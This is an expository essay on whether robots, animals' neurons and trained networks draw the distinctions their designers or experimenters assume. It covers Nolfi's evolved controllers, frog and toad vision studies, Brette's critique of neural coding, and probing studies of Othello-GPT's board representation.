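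People tend to prefer distal descriptions. Keijzer cites an experiment in which people drank coffee and then described what they had been doing. Those with a normal cup said things like "getting energized", while those with an unwieldy cup weighing about 500 grams were more likely to mention lifting a cup to their lips. Designers who divide a robot's task into approaching and avoiding may be following the same habit.

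Nolfi looked for evolved modules that corresponded to the distal sub-behaviours and found none. One of the most successful controllers used one module each for the left wheel, picking up and releasing, and two for the right wheel. Both right-wheel modules were active in every phase, whether the robot was searching for a cylinder, carrying one, or approaching or avoiding a wall.

He worked out the controller's response to 14,400 stimuli to find out what determined the switch between the two modules. The stimuli covered 180 orientations and 20 distances for a wall and for a cylinder, with the gripper empty and full. One module took over when an object was within about 30 millimetres and no more than about 100 degrees to either side of straight ahead. This region was much larger for walls than for cylinders. When that module was in control, the right wheel almost always turned backwards, so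 the two modules corresponded roughly to that wheel's two directions.

Nolfi gives two reasons for the mismatch. First, different distal behaviours mostly need the same responses. The robot can tell a wall from a cylinder only from a few positions, so it has no basis for responding differently at the others, and a controller with separate modules for a full and an empty gripper has to learn the same responses twice. Second, a distal division can require a complicated selector. Separate modules for approaching walls, avoiding walls, approaching cylinders and avoiding cylinders would each be easy to evolve, but to choose between them the robot would have to tell walls from cylinders all the time. If modules and selectors evolve together, selection can favour a division that keeps both simple.

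But the difficulty of telling walls from cylinders can't explain why the designer's split did badly. That controller chose between its two modules based only on whether the gripper was full, which the light barrier detected directly.

### Whether the designer's categories caused the failures

The success rates are weaker evidence against the designer's split than they first appear. If two designs were equally reliable, testing ten controllers of each would produce a gap as large as 7 to 2 about 7 per cent of the time, and one as large as 7 to 1 about 2 per cent of the time. Most of the designs also performed similarly in simulation by the last generation, so the advantage of the emergent modules was that they evolved faster and transferred better to the real robot.

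The emergent design also had more than twice as many adjustable numbers, 128 against 60 for the designer's split. Nolfi considers its longer genome a handicap, because evolution has to search a larger space. But the extra connections allow a more complex controller, and the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of leaving the division open. A designer's split with 128 adjustable numbers would have been a fairer comparison. Nolfi acknowledges that his conclusion may apply only, or especially, to neural controllers, which have to produce sharp changes in behaviour from weighted sums.

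The mismatch inside the evolved controllers depends on how the modules arose, not on which design performed best. In *Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization*, Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues (2000) simulated the same task with networks that began with one module per motor output. A mutation could duplicate a module, and the two copies could then diverge. A network with all its modules duplicated would have the same layout as the earlier emergent design. At the highest duplication rate, the networks that could duplicate modules performed as well as networks that had two modules per output from the start.

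Their modules, however, specialised much more by high-level behaviour. Calabretta and colleagues suggest that after a duplication, evolution first changes when each copy is in control. Each copy then adapts to the circumstances in which the network uses it, which makes the division hard to undo. So evolved modules can come close to an observer's categories, but nobody could use the network's layout or score to tell whether they had.

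### Goals that belong to the system

Even when evolution chooses the modules, a designer still chooses the goal. Froese and Ziemke (2009) point out in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that an evolutionary algorithm needs a designer to specify, at least roughly, which individuals to evaluate and select. They also deny that labelling one of a robot's inputs "thirst" gives the robot a desire to drink. In one of their examples, a robot has to keep moving around a table without falling off. If an experimenter added a rule that it must stay on one side, crossing over would count as a failure but would make no difference to the robot.

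Froese and Ziemke draw on enactive cognitive science, which holds that the activity of keeping itself alive gives an organism its own world, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll called an Umwelt. They propose two design principles. The system must generate its own identity, as a living cell does by continually producing its own parts. It must also regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive. What is good or bad for the system would then depend on its own continued existence, as in Bickhard's account of function.

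Froese and Ziemke describe simulations that partly satisfy each principle. In one, Ezequiel Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. Whenever a neuron left that range, its incoming connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which made the robots turn away from lights and pushed their neurons out of range. As the connections changed, some robots eventually began approaching lights again, although evolution had never exposed them to swapped sensors. But the designer had imposed the range, and Froese and Ziemke note that the neurons could in principle return to it without the robots approaching lights again.

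Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell whose membrane keeps breaking and repairing itself with material made inside. When the concentration of its raw material varied around it, the cell moved towards higher concentrations, because its membrane broke and mended more often on the side facing away from them. Nobody had given it sensors or a rule for steering. Froese and Ziemke consider this a minimal model of a system with its own goals. However, the cell could not regulate its own movement, and no artificial system at that time had met both principles.

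The cell is poor evidence about representation, since its movement can be explained without any internal state that stands for the concentration. Froese and Ziemke would not see this as a failure, because they reject the view that thoughts are about things through having content that matches an independent reality. Their proposal is mainly about whether anything matters to the system. Knowing that a system meets both principles would not tell us which distinctions its internal states draw.

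### Learning about objects by circling them

Constructivist AI, inspired by the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, addresses those distinctions more directly. Its agents are supposed to build their knowledge through sensing and acting. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a review of such systems, describes an influential early one by Gary Drescher. Its basic unit records a context, an action and a result. For example, the agent sees its hand in one position, moves it backward and then sees it in another. The system can chain these units together and invent new items. A later system by Filipo Perotto and colleagues adds elements to represent hidden properties. This is closer to what Clancey wanted because the program can add variables that nobody listed, though it still starts with some innate knowledge and a learning procedure that its designer wrote.

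*Artificial Intelligence without Using Ontological Data about a Presupposed Reality* (Georgeon, Mille and Gay, 2016) proposed agents that learn from regularities in their own experience of sensing and acting, without data about a predefined domain. *Simultaneous Localization and Active Phenomenon Inference (SLAPI)* (Georgeon, Vidal and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to a small real robot with an echo sensor, light sensors facing the floor and no camera. Its estimates of how far it had moved could be wrong by about 20 per cent. The robot's program represents an object as a "phenomenon", a set of interactions that the object makes possible, each with a position in space.

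As the robot circles an object, the program records where each echo seems to come from. At first it uses the robot's estimated position to work out the object's outline. When an echo matches the first one in both position and direction, the program counts a completed circuit and treats the outline as more reliable. After several circuits, it stops revising the outline and uses it to correct the estimate of the robot's position. The outlines in the published examples are rough, but they distinguish one moneybox from two standing side by side.

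This is a proof of concept for learning an object's shape and position with poor sensors, but much weaker evidence that a robot can discover for itself that the world contains objects. Georgeon and colleagues gave the program a fixed model of where the sensors were on the robot's body, a rule for grouping nearby echoes into one phenomenon, and ready-made behaviours that tended to make the robot circle whatever it detected. The method also requires convex objects that the robot doesn't confuse with one another. The later model in *Artificial Enactive Inference in Three-Dimensional World* also assumes that the agent acts in a three-dimensional Euclidean space containing objects.

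### Commitments in the sensors, the body and the score

An obvious objection to all these projects is that choosing a robot's sensors, body and measure of success already commits the designer to a description of the world. Nolfi made many such choices. He built in "pick up" and "release" as ready-made sequences of movements, each triggered by a single unit, and gave networks a small reward for picking up a cylinder even if they never got it out of the arena. Robots carrying a cylinder rarely met another one and so didn't evolve to avoid it, so Nolfi placed a new cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up. The distinction between a full and an empty gripper therefore shaped the training of every design, including the one whose divisions were meant to evolve.

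The body matters too. Keijzer observes that wheels make it easy to cross a flat floor, because a few motor signals reliably produce a few movements of the whole robot. Someone who builds a wheeled robot has therefore already made "forward" a basic unit of its behaviour. A leech has no such simple command. It grips with its rear sucker, stretches forward, attaches its front sucker, releases the rear one and draws its body up behind.

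This reply is correct, and it rules out any claim to have built a robot without a designer's ontology. But the designer's choices mostly limit which distinctions a robot can draw, without determining which of those it will draw. Nolfi's choice of sensors, motors and rewards did not specify that a controller would use its only pair of competing modules for the right wheel. It did ensure that, from most positions, no controller could tell a wall from a cylinder by its current sensor readings, however long it evolved.

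## Animals, brains and the experimenter's categories

An animal has no designer, so the description of its world comes from whoever is studying it, and that person has human senses. Uexküll's best-known example of an Umwelt, an organism's own world, is the tick's. After mating, a female tick climbs a bush and waits. She has no eyes, though her skin is sensitive to light. When a mammal passes below, the smell of butyric acid from its skin makes her let go. If she lands on it, the touch of its hair sets her moving about, and when she reaches warm, bare skin she bores in and sucks. She will suck up any liquid at the right temperature, even if it isn't blood.

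A person watching a deer sees its colour and size, and that it is heading towards a stream. A tick responds only to the deer's smell, hair and warmth, and would respond in the same way to a dog. Even "mammal" is the observer's category, because each signal only has to trigger the tick's next step, and nothing in the tick needs to represent the smell, hair and warmth as properties of one animal.

Feiten (2020), in *Mind After Uexküll*, distinguishes two senses of Umwelt. The thinner sense is the physical properties that an organism's body allows it to perceive and act on. Uexküll usually meant the world that an individual animal constructs and experiences. Dennett uses the thinner sense when he calls the Umwelt an organism's ontology and compares it with the ontology of a bank of lifts, meaning the kinds of things and situations the lifts have to distinguish. Feiten objects that this makes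 Uexküll seem to agree that animals are machines, a view he attacked. The objection is historically fair, but the thinner sense is enough for asking which distinctions an animal's behaviour depends on. Uexküll thought scientists had an Umwelt too, and that better instruments bring them closer to things without giving them new sense organs.

### What the fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond to

Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's eye with small spots of light and found fibres in the optic nerve that fired when a spot went on, when it went off, or both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues suspected that these findings were true but misleading. A spot of light has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness, and any of these might matter to a frog. They therefore decided to show frogs as wide a range of things as they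 could, including things a frog would eat or flee from.

Lettvin and colleagues held each frog still, facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. A magnet behind the hemisphere moved objects over its inner surface while an electrode recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from their endings in the brain. Nearly all the fibres belonged to four groups. One responded to sharp edges, moving or still, and another only to moving edges. A third responded to dimming over a wide area. The fourth group, which they called convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with a curved boundary.

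A convexity detector fired when an object about 3 degrees wide or smaller entered its part of the visual field, and kept firing if the object stopped there. A tenth of a second of darkness ended the response, which didn't resume when the light returned. The detector didn't respond when a large dark square crossed the field with a straight edge first, but it responded well when a corner came first. It also didn't respond when Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

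Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They concluded that the eye sends the brain an already organised account of the scene rather than a copy of the pattern of light. They compared the eye to a man who reports on clouds to a weather station in code. Anyone who tried to work out the code by flashing lights at him would fail, because its terms describe clouds.

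The photograph test is good evidence that these fibres don't respond to brightness, since the waving photograph changed the light on the retina far more than the small object did. But Lettvin and colleagues didn't interfere with the fibres, so their recordings can't show that a frog's snapping depends on them. There were also too many combinations of properties to measure the effect of each one separately, so they named whatever quality each group of fibres seemed to detect, and "convexity" summarizes the results of the tests they thought to run.

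### Which moving shapes toads treat as prey

From the early 1960s, the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert worked in the other direction, starting with behaviour. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how the experimenters moved a flat black shape around a common toad at constant speed against a white background and counted how often the toad turned towards it. They varied the shape by lengthening a stripe in its direction of movement, lengthening it at right angles to that direction, or enlarging a square in both dimensions.

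Within limits, toads treated a moving shape as prey when it was lengthened along its path, and as something else, possibly a threat, when it was lengthened across its path. Ewert's laboratory called a stripe moving lengthwise a "worm" and the same stripe moving broadside an "antiworm". A horizontal stripe is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down, so the toad's category depends on the relation between shape and movement. The prey category covers beetles, woodlice and millipedes as well as worms. Its boundary also shifts with the toad's motivation. In the mating season, toads attend mainly to possible mates, and it takes more to make them hunt or flee.

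Ewert and coworkers then looked for cells whose responses varied with shape in the same way as the toad's behaviour. They found no match in the retina, but they did find one further along the visual pathway, in a type of cell called T5.2 in the optic tectum, part of the midbrain. The team recorded from these cells while toads moved freely.

| What the toad faced | T5.2 cell | Toad |
|---|---|---|
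| "Worm" at the side | Firing rose strongly | Turned towards the stripe just after the peak |
| "Worm" close in front | Firing rose briskly, then stopped during the snap | Snapped |
| "Antiworm" | One or two spikes | Stayed motionless |
| "Worm", while the toad was inattentive | Weak firing | Did nothing |
| "Worm", after damage to the pretectal thalamus | An extremely strong burst | Tried to catch it |

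For the last row, the experimenters destroyed the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits the T5.2 cells, on the side where they were recording. Afterwards, neither the cell nor the toad distinguished worms from antiworms. In other experiments, mild electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these cells triggered prey-catching without any prey in view. Together with the recordings, these results are much stronger evidence than Lettvin and colleagues had that behaviour depends on the distinction the cells make. However, the lesion and the stimulation each affected many cells, so they don't show that T5.2 cells alone produce the behaviour.

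Ewert warns against calling these cells worm detectors, because they also respond to other shapes, though less strongly. He prefers "prey detectors", and interprets their firing as a measure of how likely something is to fit the toad's category of prey. The experimenters defined that category by what toads turn towards and snap at, so the name doesn't imply that the cells respond to whether something is edible.

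A toad's turning and snapping don't reveal every distinction it makes. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, describe a set of worm-like patterns that triggered prey-catching about equally well. After a toad had seen one pattern so often that it stopped responding, some of the other patterns could revive the response. The toad could therefore tell apart patterns that it had treated alike when they were new.

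### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Philosophers have used the frog as a test case for theories of content. A frog snaps at flies, but also at pellets flicked past it. When it snaps at a pellet, it has made a mistake if the state behind the snap means "fly" or "food", but not if that state means "small dark moving thing". Evolution doesn't obviously settle what the state means. Fodor pointed out that where nearly all small dark moving things are flies, a frog that snaps at such things also catches flies, so selection favours the same frogs under either description.

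Supporters of teleosemantics, who trace content to a history of selection or learning, disagree about which part of that history counts. Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. Snapping, swallowing and digesting helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so the signal means something like "frog food here", and it is in error when a pellet triggers it. She bases content on what had to be true of the surroundings for past snaps to help. The signal could have been wrong more often than right, as long as it was right often enough to keep the frogs fed.

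The philosopher Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal, and relies heavily on research such as Ewert's. Biologists explain a toad's vision by describing which visible features its cells have the function of responding to. On her view, the toad's state represents a thing of a certain size and shape moving in a certain way. A cardboard stripe that moves lengthwise fits this content, so the toad represents it correctly. The toad can still make errors when the mechanism breaks down, as when its T5.2 cells respond to antiworms after damage to the pretectal thalamus.

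Dretske asked more of an animal before crediting it with a definite content. If a creature has only one fixed way of detecting something, nothing in its workings determines whether it represents the distant object or the nearer signal that always comes with it. He thought a creature could escape this ambiguity if it could detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones, because no single signal would then accompany every detection. Ewert reports that toads prefer worms to antiworms as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, without any experience of hunting. By Dretske's standard, this innate preference is not a belief about anything.

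Experiments can correct each of these answers without showing which one is right. Ewert's results show that "small dark moving thing" is the wrong description of what a toad responds to, since an antiworm can be as small, dark and mobile as a worm, so Neander's kind of answer has to change. A study of what ancestral toads ate could change Millikan's answer, and an experiment showing that toads learn to recognise prey by new signs could change Dretske's.

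Neander and Millikan can both account for one of Ewert's findings. A toad snaps at the front end of a moving black stripe on a white background, but at the back end of a moving white stripe on a black one, where it usually misses. In both cases it aims at the edge where the scene is getting darker. Neander can treat this as a detail of what the toad's visual system responds to, while Millikan can treat the second snap as a mistake about where the food is. They disagree about whether a statement of content should explain how the toad's vision works or why snapping has kept toads alive.

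Neander's answer is the better guide to the narrower question of which distinctions the toad's own states make. The experimenters could change a cell's firing by rotating a stripe 90 degrees, and a piece of inedible card was enough to make it fire. "Food" explains why toads have such cells, but it would not help an engineer much in predicting what makes them fire.

### Who can read a neural code

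In Ewert's work, toads sorted the shapes, but in many brain recordings the experimenter sorts the stimuli and then looks for activity that varies with them. Neuroscientists often say that such activity "codes for" the feature the experimenter varied. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to this phrasing in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), arguing that these codes depend on details of the experiment that the neural activity doesn't carry.

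Brette uses the example of a neuron in the primary visual cortex in *On the notion of information in neuroscience* and a related blog post. An experimenter shows an animal bars at different angles, counts the neuron's spikes (its brief electrical pulses) and plots the counts against the angles. If the neuron fires 30 times a second for a vertical bar and 10 times for a horizontal one, someone who later sees a count of 10 can infer from the graph that the bar was horizontal.

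The experimenter can infer the bar's angle from the firing rate because they know that there was a bar on the screen and how strongly it stood out from the background. A faint vertical bar might produce the same 10 spikes a second as a bolder bar at another angle, and so might something that isn't a bar. The rest of the brain receives the spikes but has neither the graph relating firing rate to angle nor the experimenter's knowledge of the stimulus. Brette argues that calling vertical the neuron's "preferred" angle adds nothing to the observation that its firing rate varies with the angle, because any set of stimuli will have one that produces the most spikes.

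Like Bickhard, whose work he cites, Brette holds that a code is useful only to a reader who already understands the things it stands for. He imagines a thermometer with no markings. The height of the liquid carries as much information about temperature as a number would, but it means nothing to someone who doesn't know how height relates to temperature. That person could make sense of it only by noticing that one level goes with feeling cold and another with feeling hot. Brette suggests that temperature, for an organism, consists of such relations between its own signals and actions.

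In *Neural coding*, a reply to his critics, Brette (2019) describes a case where he thinks talk of neural coding misled researchers. People and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds mostly by the difference in loudness between their two ears. Researchers inferred that the auditory system must calculate this difference, and looked for neurons that encode it. In a part of the brainstem called the lateral superior olive, they found cells whose firing rate rose or fell steadily with the difference. For decades, the field accepted that these cells subtract the loudness at one ear from the loudness at the other, though a few researchers noticed that the cells also responded to timing, overall loudness and pitch content. In 2018, Franken and colleagues found that experimenters had mostly been recording from the wrong cells. The cells that send signals on to other areas fire only briefly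 when a sound comes from one side, so earlier researchers had missed them.

The case shows how easily researchers can end a search for a chosen variable too soon. It is weaker evidence against neural codes in general, because the researchers who found the mistake also relied on recordings of how cells respond to sounds, and the newly found cells might encode the loudness difference in another form.

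### Replies to Brette

In one of the 27 published commentaries on Brette's article, Lee de-Wit and colleagues accept that researchers often concentrate on what an experimenter can decode from neural activity, when the important question is what the rest of the brain could decode. The two can differ a great deal. For example, an experimenter's computer program might combine signals from hundreds of neurons that have no common target, so no cell in the brain could combine them the same way. On this view, researchers can keep the idea of a neural code if they check that some other part of the brain can decode the activity.

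Brette goes further and questions whether neurons decode spikes at all. An experimenter's decoder turns spikes back into the experimenter's units, such as degrees of an angle, while neurons turn spikes only into more spikes or movements. If "decoding" just means that later neurons respond to earlier ones, he sees no reason to call it decoding.

He also distinguishes behaving as if one calculated something from actually calculating it. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that an animal steering by the sun must subtract the sun's compass direction from its intended course, and so must encode both angles. Brette replies that the evidence for this is entirely behavioural, so it can show that the animal gets where the calculation would take it, but not anything specific about the brain. Dennett's intentional stance differs from a claim about internal states in the same way, because it needs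 only good predictions.

Other critics defend the causal side of the idea. Brette argued that only whole organisms have functions, and that a code implies a one-way chain of causes from stimulus to behaviour, whereas neurons affect one another and the surroundings in loops. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, respond that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, as when they say that the heart's function is to circulate blood. They think Brette confuses the structure of the concept with the structure of the brain. One-way relations between each pair of elements are compatible with loops in the system as a whole. Engineers also successfully model continuous behaviour, such as handwriting and robot control, as a series of discrete steps.

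Brette answers with the example of three gears that all touch. Any two would turn, but the three together lock, and nobody could discover this by studying the pairs. He also describes a car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. Those who arrive early find a space, and any one person who starts arriving earlier will find one too. Observation and intervention both suggest that arriving early solves the problem, but it would not help if everybody did it.

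The car park example is a useful warning to anyone who relies on interventions, but it isn't an argument against interventions themselves. Changing one person's arrival time gives the right answer about that person, and changing everyone's would quickly reveal the shortage of spaces. Barack and Jaegle are right that loops don't rule out assigning functions to parts. They say they also disagree with Brette about representation but set that aside, so their reply doesn't address his complaint that experimenters choose the variables.

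### Four measures of a representation

Barack is also one of the philosophers and neuroscientists behind a 2026 review, *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, by Stephan Pohl and colleagues. It sorts the evidence for a claim that a neural response r represents a feature s into four kinds. Three of them concern how r relates to s and to some other feature n. The review defines these with entropy, H, and mutual information, I, which measures how much of the uncertainty about one variable disappears once another is known:

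- **Sensitivity**, I(s; r) / H(s), is high when someone could infer the feature from the response.
- **Specificity**, I(s; r) / H(r), is high when the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), is high when, for a given value of s, the response doesn't depend on n.

The fourth kind, functionality, is actual use by later processes in the brain, as in Baker and colleagues' Level 3.

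Pohl and colleagues illustrate the measures with the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Experimenters hypothesise that a response in the person's brain represents ripeness, but red apples also tend to be ripe. Suppose half the apples are ripe, half are red, and colour and ripeness go together nine times in ten. A response that follows colour would then have a sensitivity to ripeness of about 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the experimenters compare only apples of the same colour, the sensitivity drops to zero. The response's invariance to colour is also zero, so the response represents colour. An experimenter who had not thought to measure colour would have reported a response to ripeness.

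Researchers can't locate a feature's representation in the brain by sensitivity alone. Information about a feature can't increase as signals pass from one stage of the brain to the next, so the earliest stages are at least as sensitive as the later ones. With a sophisticated enough decoder, researchers can read an object's category from early visual areas. At later stages, responses become more specific to the category and vary less with details such as the object's orientation.

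The best evidence of functionality comes from interventions. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons in MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex. When they stimulated neurons that respond best to one direction of motion, the monkeys reported motion in that direction more often. Stimulating a different area, LIP, changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as evidence that LIP represents the strength of the evidence for a direction. Where researchers can't intervene, they can estimate how much information the stimulus, the neural response and the behaviour all share, but an unrecorded response elsewhere in the brain might still be what causes the behaviour.

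These tests answer part of Brette's objection. Stimulating the neurons changed the monkeys' reports in the way the experimenters' graphs predicted, even though the monkeys had no access to those graphs, so the relation between those neurons and motion matters to the animal as well as to the experimenter. It is less clear that "direction of motion" is the animal's own variable, because the experimenters chose that feature and the monkeys had to answer in terms of it. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures of sensitivity and invariance depend on the experimental conditions and on which features the researchers include.

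Ewert's cells are an example of the second problem. In toads immobilised with a drug, cells in the tectum responded to how large an object looked, so a small square nearby had the same effect as a large one further away. In toads that were free to move, the cells responded to the object's actual size.

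## Testing trained networks for the designer's variables

Researchers can record every internal state of a trained network, change any of them and repeat a test thousands of times, which Ewert couldn't do with a toad. If they also generated the training data, they know exactly what the network's world contains. But they still have to choose which variables to look for, and in the best-known case the obvious choice was wrong.

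### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

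Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It is a transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models. Each game was a list of the squares where the players had put their discs, and the task was to predict the next square. The researchers did not give it the rules, the board or the colours of the discs, or tell it which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

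Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time. Because a person would predict legal moves by keeping track of the board, Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the network.

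Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each layer summarises the moves so far in 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the numbers, were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. They were wrong on 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network, so training had made little difference. Non-linear probes, which pass the numbers through a small network, were wrong on as few as 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the untrained network.

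The researchers then tested whether the network used the board information that the non-linear probes had decoded. They adjusted the 512 numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the adjustment at successive layers because a later layer could restore the disc's original colour. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

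This was strong evidence that something equivalent to the board affects the network's predictions. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was inherently non-linear.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that didn't fit this conclusion. It responded when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when D1 was black and E2 was white on even-numbered moves. These rules are opposites in terms of colour, but in both cases the opponent holds D1 and the player about to move holds E2. If the next square on the diagonal beyond D1 is empty, the player can legally move there.

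The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rules are the same for each. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, not on whether they are black or white.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. These probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" reached at most about 75 per cent on the same network. Hazineh and colleagues found almost the same gap in networks they trained themselves, with accuracies of 75 to 76 per cent at best for colour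 and 99.5 per cent for ownership.

Changing the network's predictions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues' probe associated a direction in the 512 numbers with "mine" on a given square, and they added that direction to the network's state at each layer. The predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

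### Why the colours were hard to find

A little algebra shows how a board could be easy to read in one vocabulary and hard to read in the other. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move when c and t are equal, so their product, m = ct, is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since t² is always 1, c = mt. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can therefore translate either description exactly into the other.

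| Disc on the square | Player about to move | t | m | c = m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | Black | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the network's states contain m and t, and a linear probe tries to recover the colour from them. The probe calculates am + bt + k for some fixed a, b and k, and answers "black" if the result is positive and "white" if it is negative. To get both black cases right, it needs

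a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0.

Adding these gives 2k > 0, so k must be positive. To get both white cases right, it needs

−a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0.

Adding these gives 2k < 0, so k must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. In practice the probe does worse than this suggests. If the four cases are equally common, neither m nor t is correlated with the colour, so ordinary training leaves the probe's weights near zero and its accuracy is about chance.

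This explains two of Nanda's other observations. When he trained a linear probe for colour on only the odd-numbered moves, or only the even-numbered ones, it was almost perfect, because t is then constant and the colour is m on one set of moves and −m on the other. The same probe worked fairly well on the other moves if he reversed its predictions. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' non-linear probe had learned to combine the turn with the owner, which amounts to multiplying them. If so, the probe itself was converting owner into colour.

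The average and difference of two temperatures would not have caused this trouble, because translating them takes only addition and subtraction. A failed linear probe therefore rules out only the simplest translations.

The interventions give a reason to prefer "mine" to "black" as the network's own variable, even if each vocabulary translates exactly into the other. Adding the same direction makes a disc "mine" on every move. To make it black, a researcher would have to add that direction when black is about to move and subtract it when white is.

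### How much the moves alone give away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of a score like the linear probe's 75 per cent for colours needs no knowledge of the board. As a baseline, he gave a simple predictor a summary of the moves, including which player had put a disc on each square and how long ago, but did not work out which discs had since flipped. Because the moves determine the board, perfect accuracy is possible in principle, so Garg measured how much of the gap between the baseline and 100 per cent each probe closed.

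| Probe of Othello-GPT | Accuracy | Baseline without flips | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74.5% | 80% | None |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

The linear probe for colours did worse than a predictor that ignores flipping, and even less information may be enough to explain its score. About 46 per cent of squares in Garg's positions were empty, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy within the first layer. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and guessed the colours of the others at random would be right about 73 per cent of the time. The linear probe evidently captured where the discs were but almost nothing about their colours, as the algebra predicts.

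Garg's figure for the non-linear probe is probably too low, because he trained his probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues, whose probes reached 98.3 per cent accuracy. Against the same baseline, that accuracy would close about 91 per cent of the gap. The result for "mine" and "theirs" doesn't need this correction, and it is good evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The baseline is still a choice, and Garg notes that a predictor that roughly guessed flips would set a higher one.

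### Where the network uses the board

Hazineh and colleagues found that a probe can read the board from a network's internal states even when the network doesn't use it to predict moves. They trained networks of different sizes and edited their internal states to represent a different board. Even a network with a single layer represented the owners of discs linearly, but changing that representation didn't alter its predictions in the expected way. The change did have the expected effect in networks with four or eight layers, mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. The probe was near its most accurate in the last two layers of the largest network, but changing the board there had no effect on the predicted next move. They suggest that the network has finished using the board by then.

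Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is "theirs" and whether E2 is "mine". This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth of the network's eight layers. They then silenced the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move legal. For moves away from the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is selective, but the network still predicted the move in most positions, so other neurons must contribute.

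Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that changing this representation affects its predictions. They hadn't expected this, because a program that updates a board after every move would need a list of flipped discs, but a transformer doesn't process the game that way. In the second half of the game, the network often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board correctly. A simpler rule may be enough at that stage, because few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

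It is harder to tell how far these findings extend to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The error rate rose to between about 3 and 6 per cent when a model had to produce two moves in a row. They also looked for a linear map from one model's internal states to another's. After mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97 per cent, which Yuan and Søgaard regard as stronger evidence for a shared representation of the board than the earlier probes provided.

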